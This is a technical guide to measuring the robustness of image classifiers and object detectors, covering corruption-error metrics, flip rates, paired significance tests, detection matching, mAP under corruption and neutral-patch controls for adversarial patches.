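A few hundred images are enough to detect a large change but not a small one. If repeated calls on each image agree at the start and again at the end, and none of 300 images changes its answer between the two, up to 1% of answers could still have drifted. When the check finds drift, the time stamps may show when it happened, and the experimenter can analyse the calls before and after that point separately. If clean and perturbed images were not interleaved, one of those groups may contain no clean images, and in that case the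 experimenter must run both conditions again.

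## Comparing classifier outputs before and after

Robustness papers use several measures to compare a classifier's clean and perturbed outputs, and each uses a different part of the clean run.

| Measure | Calculation | What it takes from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy | Average accuracy |
| Corruption error | Error on corrupted images, divided by a reference model's error on them | Nothing |
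| Relative corruption error | Rise in error, divided by the reference model's rise | Average error of both models |
| Flip probability | Share of comparisons in which the label changes | The label of each image |
| Attack success | Share of initially correct images that the attack makes wrong | Which images were correct |

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption error is the usual score on ImageNet-C. Let E(f, s, c) be the share of images that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier:

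CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% means that it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

Clean error doesn't appear in this formula, so a paper that reports only mCE hasn't compared before with after. Relative corruption error does make that comparison:

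Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

Hendrycks and Dietterich print this formula without the square brackets, so a programmer could subtract the clean error once instead of at every severity. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, include the brackets, and the original results match that version. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6%, and ResNet-50's corruption error of 80% means its average error is about 71%. Subtracting the clean errors of 43.5% and 23.9% leaves rises of about 45 points for AlexNet and 47 for ResNet-50. The ratio of ResNet-50's rise to AlexNet's is 104%, the published value. Subtracting only once would give about 83%.

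Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any model can serve as the reference, but scores with different references aren't comparable. *From Code to Field* (2025), a study of mango leaf diseases, divides by the errors of ResNet-101, so a score of 100 there represents ResNet-101's performance rather than AlexNet's. The reference also determines how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's error is 56.5% on brightened images and 92.3% under impulse noise, so an extra point of error on brightened images raises mCE 1.6 times as much as an extra point under impulse noise. For relative corruption error, the divisors are 13.0 and 48.8 points, so the extra point on brightened images counts almost four times as much.

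### Why the rankings can disagree

Ranking models by their error on corrupted images can give a different order from ranking them by how much their error rises. Here are two invented models and an invented reference:

| | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Rise | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 37.5% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 38% | 8 points | 47.5% | 20% |
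| Reference | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 100% | 100% |

Model A is the better choice for use in fog because it makes fewer mistakes there, even though fog increases model B's error rate less. But a model that guesses at random gets a perfect relative score, because fog doesn't increase its error rate at all.

The same thing happens with real models. These are results from Hendrycks and Dietterich, where the mean flip rate measures how often labels change, again relative to AlexNet:

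| | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% | 72.8% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 58.0% |

VGG-19 beats ResNet-18 on mCE but loses to it on relative mCE. AlexNet ranks last on mCE but first on relative mCE, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from this that corruption robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

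That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Averaged over all the corruptions, AlexNet's error is about 79% and ResNet-50's about 61% (calculated from the rounded figures in the paper), so ResNet-50 loses about 37 points of accuracy and AlexNet about 35. But AlexNet's clean accuracy is lower to begin with, so it keeps only 37% of it, while ResNet-50 keeps about 51%.

Saxena and colleagues define "relative corruption error" differently, as the accuracy drop divided by the accuracy that the image adds over having no image. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the average over all 133 perturbations is −6.8%, so the model was slightly more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. The image adds only 7.1 points for this model, so the average gain is about half a point, or two to three questions out of 532.

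### Flip probability

Flip probability comes from ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark in which each clean image starts a sequence of more than 30 slightly altered frames. With m sequences of n frames each, it is

FP = (number of frames whose label differs from the comparison frame's) / (m(n − 1)).

For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the classifier's prediction on each frame with its prediction on the clean image. For gradual changes such as brightening or rotation, they compare it with the prediction on the previous frame. They divide the classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's to get the flip rate, then average over perturbations to get the mean flip rate in the table above.

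The measured flip rate can depend heavily on which frame each prediction is compared with. Suppose a 31-frame sequence starts with the clean image, and a model labels the first 15 frames "cat" and the other 16 "dog". Comparing neighbouring frames gives one flip in 30, or 3%, while comparing each later frame with the clean image gives 16 in 30, or 53%. If the label instead alternates between cat and dog, neighbouring frames always disagree, but only half the later frames disagree with the clean image. An experimenter who wants to know whether the model keeps its clean prediction under perturbation should compare with the clean image.

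*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies label flip probability to models that match images with text. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares classifiers with 7,718 people using a similar measure, the share of images whose label stays the same. No participant saw the same picture twice, so the clean and corrupted answers for each picture came from different people. Two people can disagree about an uncorrupted picture, so the human score presumably includes some disagreement that corruption didn't cause. This would make people look less consistent than they are, yet none of the models fully matched them.

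### The paired two-by-two table

Most of the statistics for comparing a clean and a perturbed run come from one small table. Suppose a classifier gets 7,600 of 10,000 clean images right and 7,520 right after a perturbation:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 7,370 | 230 | 7,600 |
| Wrong before | 150 | 2,250 | 2,400 |
| Total | 7,520 | 2,480 | 10,000 |

Let b be the 230 images that went from right to wrong, c the 150 that went from wrong to right, and N the number of images. The accuracy drop is

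(b − c) / N = 80 / 10,000 = 0.8 percentage points.

To find how precise this is, score each image +1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The drop is the average score, and its standard error is

√[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / √N = √(0.0380 − 0.0001) / 100 ≈ 0.19 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points, so a drop of zero is implausible.

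If the experimenter has only the two accuracies and treats the runs as independent, the standard error is

√[0.760 × 0.240/10,000 + 0.752 × 0.248/10,000] ≈ 0.61 points.

The interval now runs from −0.4 to 2.0 points, so the same drop looks like chance. The independent formula allows for one run having easier images than the other, which can't happen when both runs use the same images. An experiment with separate clean and perturbed images would need about 97,000 of each to be as precise as the paired comparison with 10,000.

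Pairing helps most when the classifier's answer changes on few images. Wang finds that when two different language models are compared, pairing typically reduces the standard error by a factor of only about 1.4, compared with 3.1 here. A severe corruption that changes a large share of the answers will also reduce the benefit.

#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. The images that stayed right or stayed wrong don't affect it. If the perturbation made errors and corrections equally likely, each of the 380 changed images would be like a coin toss, and b would be about 190 with a standard deviation of √380/2 ≈ 9.7. The observed 230 is about 4.1 standard deviations above that:

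z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 80 / √380 ≈ 4.1.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 20,000 experiments. The formula for independent samples gives z ≈ 1.3, which is not significant.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example in which accuracies alone can't show whether two classifiers differ significantly. The classifiers score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 cases. In one version, only the better classifier is right on 11 cases, and only the other is right on 1. In a second version with the same accuracies, the counts are 25 and 15. The exact two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.006 for the first version and p ≈ 0.15 for the second.

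*Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the exact binomial version of the test when fewer than 25 images changed and an approximation otherwise. The exact version is almost instant to compute for any realistic count, so there is little reason to use the approximation. With five or fewer changes, the exact version can't reach the 5% level even if all the changes go the same way, because five fair coin tosses all land on the same side 6.25% of the time.

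#### What the counts leave out

The model may also have changed its label for some of the 2,250 images it got wrong both times. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the images into five groups: harmful flips, corrections, retained correct answers, persistent errors (the same wrong label twice) and changed errors (a different wrong label).

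The two accuracies and the flip rate don't determine the sizes of these groups. Suppose 200 of the 2,250 images misclassified both times went from one wrong label to another, so 580 labels changed in all. A reader who knows just the accuracies of 76.0% and 75.2% and the flip rate of 5.8% can work out only that there were between 80 and 330 harmful flips. A paper should therefore report the counts.

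Even the five counts may not show a change if the system accepts only confident answers. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the system accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.8, and the model labels two clean images correctly, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. After the perturbation, one answer is correct at 0.6 and the other is wrong at 0.8. If the image first labeled at 0.9 is now wrong, the system has replaced an accepted correct answer with an accepted error. If that image is still correct, the system now rejects a correct answer that it used to accept. The counts are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the saved outputs for each image.

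Those outputs can also help choose which images to test in later experiments. Wei and colleagues took images that 44 classifiers had labelled correctly and ranked them by how much probability the true label kept under artificial corruptions. They then looked for failures among photographs of the same images shown on a screen or printed on paper. For mild screen photographs, testing the riskiest 20% of images found 67% of the failures, compared with 58% when they ranked by confidence on the clean images. For prints, the figures were 45% and 36%.

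### Changed answers and the noise floor

The net loss of 80 correct classifications and the 380 images whose classification changed between right and wrong both matter. A correction elsewhere doesn't help a user who needs the right label for one of the 230 newly misclassified images, and those images are the ones to inspect for a cause. But some of the 380 classifications might have changed without any perturbation.

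Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured such changes for a language model on 25,282 text questions. When they ran the same command twice, 1.31% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Two of the versions they tested at lower numerical precision changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores. The first was no less accurate than the original, while the second lost 0.79 points, a drop far too large to be chance.

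Kübler and colleagues conclude that the flip rate is a poor test of whether a model has got worse, and that there is no principled way to state a null hypothesis about flips. Their argument is sound for overall accuracy. Random changes are equally likely in either direction, so they make the net drop more uncertain without shifting it on average, and McNemar's test still works. This assumes that, apart from the perturbation, the clean and perturbed runs differ only by chance. A change of batch size or resizing method between runs can shift accuracy in one direction, and a researcher using the test would mistake that shift for an effect of the perturbation.

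Researchers often run robustness experiments to test whether a perturbation changes a classifier's answers at all. Under the null hypothesis, the perturbation has no effect, so the perturbed run is just another clean run. It should then disagree with the original clean run about as often as a repeat clean run does.

In a hypothetical experiment, 580 labels differ from the original run after the perturbation and 100 differ in the repeat clean run, with 60 images in both groups. That leaves 520 images that changed only in the perturbed run and 40 that changed only in the repeat. McNemar's test on these counts gives z = 480/√560 ≈ 20, so the perturbation clearly changed the labels. If the repeat run had changed 550 labels, with 300 images in both groups, the split would be 280 to 250 and z would be only 1.3. McNemar's test checks whether there is an effect, and the disagreement identity in the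 section on repeat clean runs estimates its size.

### Selecting images that were correct at first

If attack success is counted only among images the model classified correctly at first, the rate in the two-by-two table is 230/7,600, or 3.0%. This excludes the model's original errors but introduces a bias if the model's answers vary from run to run.

Suppose a model that samples its answers gets each image right nine times in ten. The experimenter runs the clean images once, keeps those the model answers correctly, and applies an attack that does nothing. The model then gets about 10% of the kept images wrong, which looks like a 10% attack success rate. Answering an image correctly once doesn't make the model's next answer to it more reliable. Random changes from wrong to right can't offset these errors because the experimenter has already discarded the images the model got wrong.

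In general, if a share u of all images changes between right and wrong in two clean runs and the accuracy is a, the apparent success of an attack that does nothing is about

u / 2a,

since about half the changes go from right to wrong. If 3% of the 10,000 images in the table changed this way, the formula would give 0.03/(2 × 0.76) ≈ 2.0%, or two thirds of the apparent attack success. For a classifier whose repeat clean run matches exactly, u is zero and there is no bias.

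The remedy is to run the model on the selected clean images a second time and use that error rate as the baseline. Suppose the model always gets 800 images right and gets another 200 right half the time. Selecting the images it gets right in one clean run leaves about 900. In a second clean run, it gets about 50 of these wrong, or 5.6%. If it gets 230 wrong under attack, the attack accounts for about 180 of those errors, or 20% of the 900 images. Unlike flip rates, these two error rates can simply be subtracted, because both are measured against the true label.

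The second run has to measure the error rate, so the experimenter has to keep the images the model misclassifies in it. Keeping only the images that were correct in both runs would reduce the bias but not remove it. About 850 images would remain, and the model would get about 25 of them, or 2.9%, wrong in a third clean run.

Attacks that query the model repeatedly make the problem worse. If an attack tries ten versions of an image and stops at the first wrong answer, a model that classifies each image correctly nine times in ten will fail at least once on 65% of images, even if all ten versions are identical. The experimenter should save the final attacked image and classify it again in a fresh run to check whether the image itself fools the model or the wrong answer came from run-to-run variation.

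Selection also complicates comparisons between models. If one model gets 9,000 clean images right and another gets 6,000, the first model's set probably includes harder images, which may be easier to attack. Comparing attack success on the images that both models get right removes this difference, but the result applies only to those images. Accuracy under attack on the full set is also worth reporting.

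### The smallest drop an experiment can detect

Before running the perturbed images, an experimenter can estimate how large a drop the test would detect. If p is the share of images expected to change between right and wrong, the standard error of a small drop is about √(p/N), and the smallest reliably detectable drop is about

2.8 × √(p/N).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, which gives a drop of that size an 80% chance of being statistically significant.

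| Images | 1% change | 4% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 50,000 | 0.13 points | 0.25 points | 0.4 points |

The first entry is "None" because 1% of 500 is only five images, too few to reach significance. In each row, a drop is harder to detect when more images change. Kübler and colleagues point out that the number of examples needed to detect a 0.2-point drop depends on the flip rate. A pilot run on a few hundred perturbed images gives a rough value for p. A repeat clean run usually underestimates p because it leaves out the changes that the perturbation causes.

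When a model's answers vary randomly between runs, averaging several runs reduces the difference needed for significance. Wang calculates that, on 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison of two models needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. A paired comparison needs 8 points, and a paired comparison with averaging needs between 2 and 4.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing examples that are unlikely to change. They ran a language model ten times with some added randomness and found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions always got the same score. In a later comparison, the remaining questions included 1,662 of the 1,864 changes. An image experiment could similarly use clean margins to decide which images to remove, at least for mild perturbations. The experimenter has to choose the images before seeing any perturbed results, and the drop measured on them will be larger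 than on the full set.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result doesn't show that the model is robust. Suppose that, of 500 images, 12 go from right to wrong and 8 go from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by 0.8 points, the same as in the experiment with 10,000 images, but z is only 0.9 and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −1.0 to 2.6 points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a loss of two and a half points.

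To show that an effect is negligible, the experimenter has to decide what size would matter before seeing the perturbed results. This tolerance should come from the model's intended use, such as how many extra errors per thousand images are acceptable. The test then asks whether the data rule out a drop that large. At the 5% level, the condition is

drop + 1.645 × standard error < tolerance.

| | 500 images | 10,000 images |
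|---|---|---|
| Observed drop | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Standard error | 0.89 points | 0.19 points |
| Highest plausible drop | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Significantly above zero? | No | Yes |
| Shown to be below 1.5 points? | No | Yes |

The larger experiment shows that the effect is real and that it is smaller than 1.5 points, but the smaller experiment shows neither. If a gain in accuracy would also matter, the experimenter needs to rule out a gain larger than the tolerance in the same way.

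Harmful flips need their own limit because corrections can offset them in the net accuracy drop. With 10,000 images, the perturbation passes the 1.5-point limit on the drop, but it flips 2.3% of all images from right to wrong, so it would fail a 2% limit on harmful flips.

The "benign" category in VLM-RobustBench, which covers observed drops of up to one point, shows how demanding such a test can be. Under histogram equalisation on MMMU-Pro, an average of 5.3% of answers changed between right and wrong. With 532 questions, that gives a standard error of about 1.0 point and a smallest detectable drop of about 2.8 points. A model with that flip rate would have to answer at least four more questions correctly after the perturbation than before it for the test to show that the true drop was below one point. "Benign" is a reasonable description of what Saxena and colleagues observed, but it doesn't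 establish that the perturbation is harmless.

### Many corruptions and severities

If none of the 133 settings in VLM-RobustBench had an effect, tests at the 5% level would still flag six or seven of them on average. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here, each p-value must be below 0.05/133 ≈ 0.0004, which corresponds to a z of about 3.6. The example with z = 4.1 would still be significant. The smallest detectable drop rises from 2.8 to about 4.4 standard errors.

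Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/133, the next with 0.05/132, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods remain valid when the tests are related, as they are here because they all use the same images and clean run.

Dependence between the tests matters more when the experimenter combines them into one result. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine McNemar tests from different tasks, including adding up the counts, but these methods suit separate sets of questions. Adding up the counts from 75 corruptions of the same 10,000 images treats the results as if they came from 750,000 separate images, which greatly overstates the precision.

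*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) has a similar problem. It compares a new network with an ordinary one across corruptions and training seeds, and a paired t-test on 57 pairs of accuracies gives p ≈ 0.00006. The new network did better on all 17 corruptions in the paper's table, so the direction of the effect may well be right. But the t-test assumes the pairs are independent, and these pairs share test images, several come from the same trained networks, and related corruptions such as Gaussian and shot noise tend to affect a model alike. The real p-value is probably larger, and the paper's Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this dependence.

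It is better to average over the corruptions for each image before calculating the standard error, so that each image counts once. Resampling whole images, along with all their clean and corrupted results, has the same effect. *Beyond Landmark Extraction* (2026) resamples participants instead of images, because its 2,242 test images include up to five of each person. It draws 10,000 random samples of participants, keeps each person's clean and corrupted results together, and states that it does not treat the corruption settings as independent replications.

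Reporting the worst of many settings also introduces a selection error. If 42 settings had no true effect and independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the largest observed drop would still average about 2.2 points. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the largest drop among the 42 low-severity corruptions was 2.8 points. With a standard error of about one point, that is not much more than chance would produce. The model's worst drop at any severity, 7.4 points, is much harder to explain by chance. To report a worst case, an experimenter can pick the worst setting on half of the images and measure its drop on the other half.

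## Comparing detector outputs before and after

A classifier gives one label per image, so two runs either agree on an image or disagree. Between two runs of an object detector, a box can move, change class, disappear or split into several. Some of these changes come from two filtering steps at the end of the detector, which can remove an object because of a tiny numerical difference.

### The confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression

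Before filtering, hundreds or thousands of a detector's candidate boxes usually overlap a single object, according to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), a study of patches that hide people from detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how software reduces them to a short list. The software first discards every candidate that scores below a confidence threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

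Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a detector gives a distant cyclist a score of 0.503 in the clean run. In a repeat clean run, half-precision rounding changes the score to 0.498. The score fell by only 0.005, but the cyclist no longer appears in the output. If this had happened in the perturbed run, the experimenter might have reported that the perturbation made the cyclist disappear.

Researchers who save boxes before applying the score threshold can count how many could cross it because of run-to-run variation. With a threshold of 0.5, if this variation never changes a score by more than 0.006, only boxes with clean scores between 0.494 and 0.506 could cross.

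Near-ties can also change what NMS outputs. Suppose two candidates for the same car score 0.812 and 0.811, and only one includes the wing mirror. If rounding reverses their order, NMS keeps the other box, and the car's box shifts by several pixels although neither candidate has moved. But NMS also makes detectors harder to fool. As Wu and colleagues explain, if an attack suppresses one candidate, NMS selects another, so an object disappears only when the attack suppresses all the candidates that overlap it.

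The settings of output filters such as non-maximum suppression (NMS) can change a detector's score as much as a perturbation can. In *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation*, Otani et al. (2022) tuned the NMS settings of pretrained detectors once for mAP and once for their own metric. With the same weights, VFNet scored 44 mAP under one configuration and 37 under the other. The clean and perturbed runs therefore need identical filter settings.

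A detector may return different boxes for the same image even when its settings are identical. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *TensorRT EfficientNMS plugin FP16 inconsistent(but valid) results*, a user reports getting different boxes from one saved TensorRT engine run several times on the same image, so rebuilding the engine can't have been the cause. In half precision, one run gave a box of 104 by 75 pixels with its corner at (142, 156), and another gave a box of 105 by 73 pixels at (141, 158) with the same confidence score. The user compared the data entering the NMS step byte by byte and found no difference between runs. The boxes did not vary in single precision, and the problem mostly affected images with many detections.

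This is a single user's report about an old version, TensorRT 8.4, and the thread contains no explanation from NVIDIA. Tied scores are a plausible cause. Half precision can't distinguish scores between 0.5 and 1 that differ by less than about 0.0005, so a crowded image may well contain several candidates with equal scores. Which one NMS keeps could then depend on the order the GPU processes them in. The user noticed that boxes with equal scores came out in a varying order. The two boxes in the report have an IoU of 0.96, so a sensible comparison would treat them as the same detection.

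### Matching the boxes of two runs

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, a method for testing robot software, define what counts as the same detection. They compare a detector with a deliberately altered version of itself, but their definitions also suit a clean and a perturbed run:

- A match is a pair of boxes, one from each run, with the same class and an IoU above 0.5.
- A miss is a reference box with no match in the other run.
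- A ghost is a box in the other run with no match in the reference.

From the counts they calculate

miss rate = misses / (misses + matches)

ghost rate = ghosts / (misses + matches + ghosts).

These definitions allow one box to match several others. If the perturbed run puts two boxes on one car, both can match the reference box, so the duplicate doesn't count as a ghost. To catch duplicates, the code has to pair each box with at most one other.

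It also has to choose the pairs carefully when objects stand close together. Suppose two overlapping pedestrians, A and B, have these IoUs with the new boxes X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.22 |

Simple greedy matching code takes the highest overlap first and pairs A with X. That leaves B and Y, which overlap too little to match, so the result is one match, one miss and one ghost. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives two matches and no errors. Otani and colleagues criticise the usual mAP calculation for the same greedy assignment, which can underrate a detector. Their score uses the assignment with the lowest total cost.

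The next table compares three runs on one street photograph, with a score threshold of 0.5. Each IoU is measured against the box in the clean reference run, and scores in brackets are below the threshold.

| Object | Clean reference run | Repeat clean run | Perturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | car 0.92 | car 0.92, IoU 0.99 | car 0.85, IoU 0.93 |
| Near pedestrian | person 0.81 | person 0.81, IoU 0.96 | person 0.74, IoU 0.42 |
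| Far pedestrian | person 0.503 | none (0.498) | none (0.31) |
| Bicycle | bicycle 0.66 | bicycle 0.66, IoU 1.00 | motorcycle 0.58, IoU 0.90 |
| Litter bin | none | none | dog 0.55 |
| **Matches / misses / ghosts** | | 3 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 3 |

The miss rate is 25% in the repeat clean run and 75% in the perturbed run. Both runs miss the far pedestrian, so its absence from the perturbed run is weak evidence of an effect on its own. The saved scores are more informative, because the pedestrian's score fell by 0.005 in the repeat clean run and by 0.193 in the perturbed run.

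The counts also overstate how much the perturbed output differs. The box around the near pedestrian has shrunk to the upper body and no longer overlaps the reference box enough, so the code counts one person lost and another found. The code also counts the relabelled bicycle twice. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) distinguishes recognition failures (an object lost or invented), classification failures (a wrong label) and localisation failures (a badly placed box). Under these categories, the perturbed run has one changed location, one changed label and two recognition changes (the lost pedestrian and the invented dog).

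Estimating a noise floor requires many images. Over a whole dataset, two clean runs should produce about as many ghosts as misses, because the choice of reference run is arbitrary. A clear imbalance suggests that the set-up changed between runs. For detectors with random elements, Lu and colleagues run each image several times and use a binomial test to check whether misses or ghosts occur in more runs than chance would explain. In a perturbation experiment, repeated clean runs can provide the chance rate for that test.

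### Clean detections or human annotations as the reference

So far the reference has been the detector's own clean output. Experimenters can also compare both runs with boxes drawn by human annotators, and the two references can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change:

| What happens | Compared with clean detections | Compared with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds a pedestrian, then loses it | Miss | New error |
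| It overlooks a pedestrian in both runs | No change | Error in both runs |
| It labels a shadow "person", then stops doing so | Miss | Correction |
| It overlooks a cyclist, then finds it | Ghost | Correction |

Using clean detections as the reference is a form of metamorphic testing, a technique for testing software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and checks whether it does. Wang and Su's tool, MetaOD, pastes an extra object into a photograph without covering any objects already there. The detections of the original objects should stay the same. Wang and Su found 38,345 erroneous results from 292,206 input images in eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

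As with classifiers, using the clean output as the reference requires no annotations, which Otani and colleagues point out have their own errors. But metamorphic testing can't reveal an object that the detector misses every time, and it counts a changed output as a failure even when the change corrects an error.

Wang and Su consider exact equality too strict, because boxes can drift slightly from one run to the next. Instead, they treat the clean detections as correct, calculate the mAP of the new detections against them, and require an mAP of 100%. This tolerates a box that moves by a few pixels, but not a box whose confidence falls below the threshold. Applying the same rule to a second run on the unedited photographs would show how many such failures occur when nothing has been pasted in.

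### Mean average precision under corruption

Most papers summarise a detector's accuracy with mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it, the software sorts all detections of one class across the dataset from highest to lowest score. It then goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of annotated objects found so far). The average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the average of AP over classes. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with 80 annotated classes, has a stricter version that also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

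Michaelis and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, extended the approach of ImageNet-C to detectors by corrupting three datasets: PASCAL VOC, COCO and the street scenes of Cityscapes. Let P be the detector's score on a dataset, which is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for PASCAL VOC and the stricter AP for the other two. The mean performance under corruption averages P over all corruptions c and severities s:

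mPC = average of P(c, s).

The relative performance under corruption divides this by the clean score:

rPC = mPC / P(clean).

Michaelis and colleagues report that standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their clean performance. Their remedy was to add training images with altered styles. The results tables on the project's code page, *robust detection benchmark*, include this comparison on one dataset:

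| Faster R-CNN | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| With stylised images | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |

The ratio rose by 8.7 percentage points, but not all of that rise came from better performance on corrupted images. If mPC had stayed at 18.2 while clean AP fell to 34.6, the ratio would still have risen to 52.6%. The benchmark requires entrants to submit clean AP, mPC and the ratio, so readers can see where a change in the ratio comes from.

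A stable mAP can also hide changes that matter to a user. Because mAP depends on the order of the scores and not on their size, a perturbation can lower every score without changing mAP. Suppose a blur multiplies all scores by 0.6 and changes nothing else. mAP stays the same, provided that the software calculates it from boxes saved before any score threshold is applied. But a product that uses a threshold of 0.5 will now miss the objects it used to detect with clean scores between 0.5 and 0.83.

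False detections may not lower mAP either. Once the detector has found every annotated object of a class, further wrong boxes with lower scores leave the area under the curve unchanged. MetaOD's 100% rule has the same problem, so a low-scoring false detection could pass the test. mAP also doesn't give each image equal weight. Otani and colleagues construct an example in which a detector returns nothing for two of three images and still gets the same mAP as one that returns boxes for all three.

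For these reasons it helps to report mAP together with the misses and ghosts at the threshold that the intended application would use.

### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test needs a right or wrong answer for each image, and mAP doesn't provide one. Nor is there a simple formula for its standard error, because the calculation ranks detections from all the images together. The paired bootstrap gets around this by resampling. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) describes the procedure for comparing two systems, and it works equally well for one detector under two conditions:

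1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the clean mAP and the perturbed mAP on this same sample.
3. Keep the difference between them.
4. Repeat these steps 1,000 to 5,000 times.

The middle 95% of the stored differences gives a 95% interval for the drop. Four invented resamples show why both scores must come from the same sample:

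| Resample | Clean mAP | Perturbed mAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 35.4 | 34.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 36.2 | 35.2 | 1.0 |

The clean scores range from 35.4 to 38.0 and the perturbed ones from 34.5 to 36.6, so the ranges overlap. Yet the perturbed score is about a point lower every time. A sample with many hard images lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared variation. *ARC-STAR* (2026), a paper on models that simulate physical systems, reports the same pattern in real data. In two of its ten test settings, the separate intervals of two methods overlapped, but the interval for their paired difference excluded zero.

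When the bootstrap draws an image twice, the code has to treat the copies as separate images. Otherwise it can match detections from both copies to the same annotated objects and count the extra detections as duplicates. For video, the experimenter should resample whole clips instead of single frames. The bootstrap interval accounts only for the choice of images, not for variation between runs.

Otani and colleagues used resampling to check whether a ranking of detectors depends on the choice of test images. They drew 100 random samples, each 30% the size of COCO's 5,000-image validation set, and calculated the mAP of five detectors on each. The distributions overlapped, so the researchers concluded that rankings could flip by chance.

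That is a fair warning about small test sets, but the overlap exaggerates the risk for the full set, because samples of 1,500 images produce a spread about 1.8 times as wide as samples of 5,000. Overlapping distributions also don't show that the detectors' order changed within any sample, just as the overlapping ranges in the invented example don't. Counting the samples in which one detector overtook another would show whether the order changed and how often.

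### Neutral patches

An adversarial patch on a person covers part of that person, so a detector may lose some people whatever is printed on the patch. A neutral patch of the same size in the same place shows how much of the effect comes from covering the object. Wu and colleagues tested several on COCO images. The figures are AP for the class "person":

| Patch | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN (R50-C4) |
|---|---|---|
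| None | 63.6 | 78.7 |
| Random pixels | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 45.9 |
| Detail of a Seurat painting | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| Patch trained against the same detector | 10.7 | 24.5 |

The trained patch lowers YOLOv2's score by 52.9 points, and a grey patch lowers it by 15.6. For Faster R-CNN, the drops are 54.2 and 32.8 points, so covering the person with grey accounts for more than half of the trained patch's effect. The estimate depends on the neutral patch used. On YOLOv2, covering the person would account for only 11.6 points with random pixels and 20.2 with the painting, so it is worth testing more than one neutral patch.

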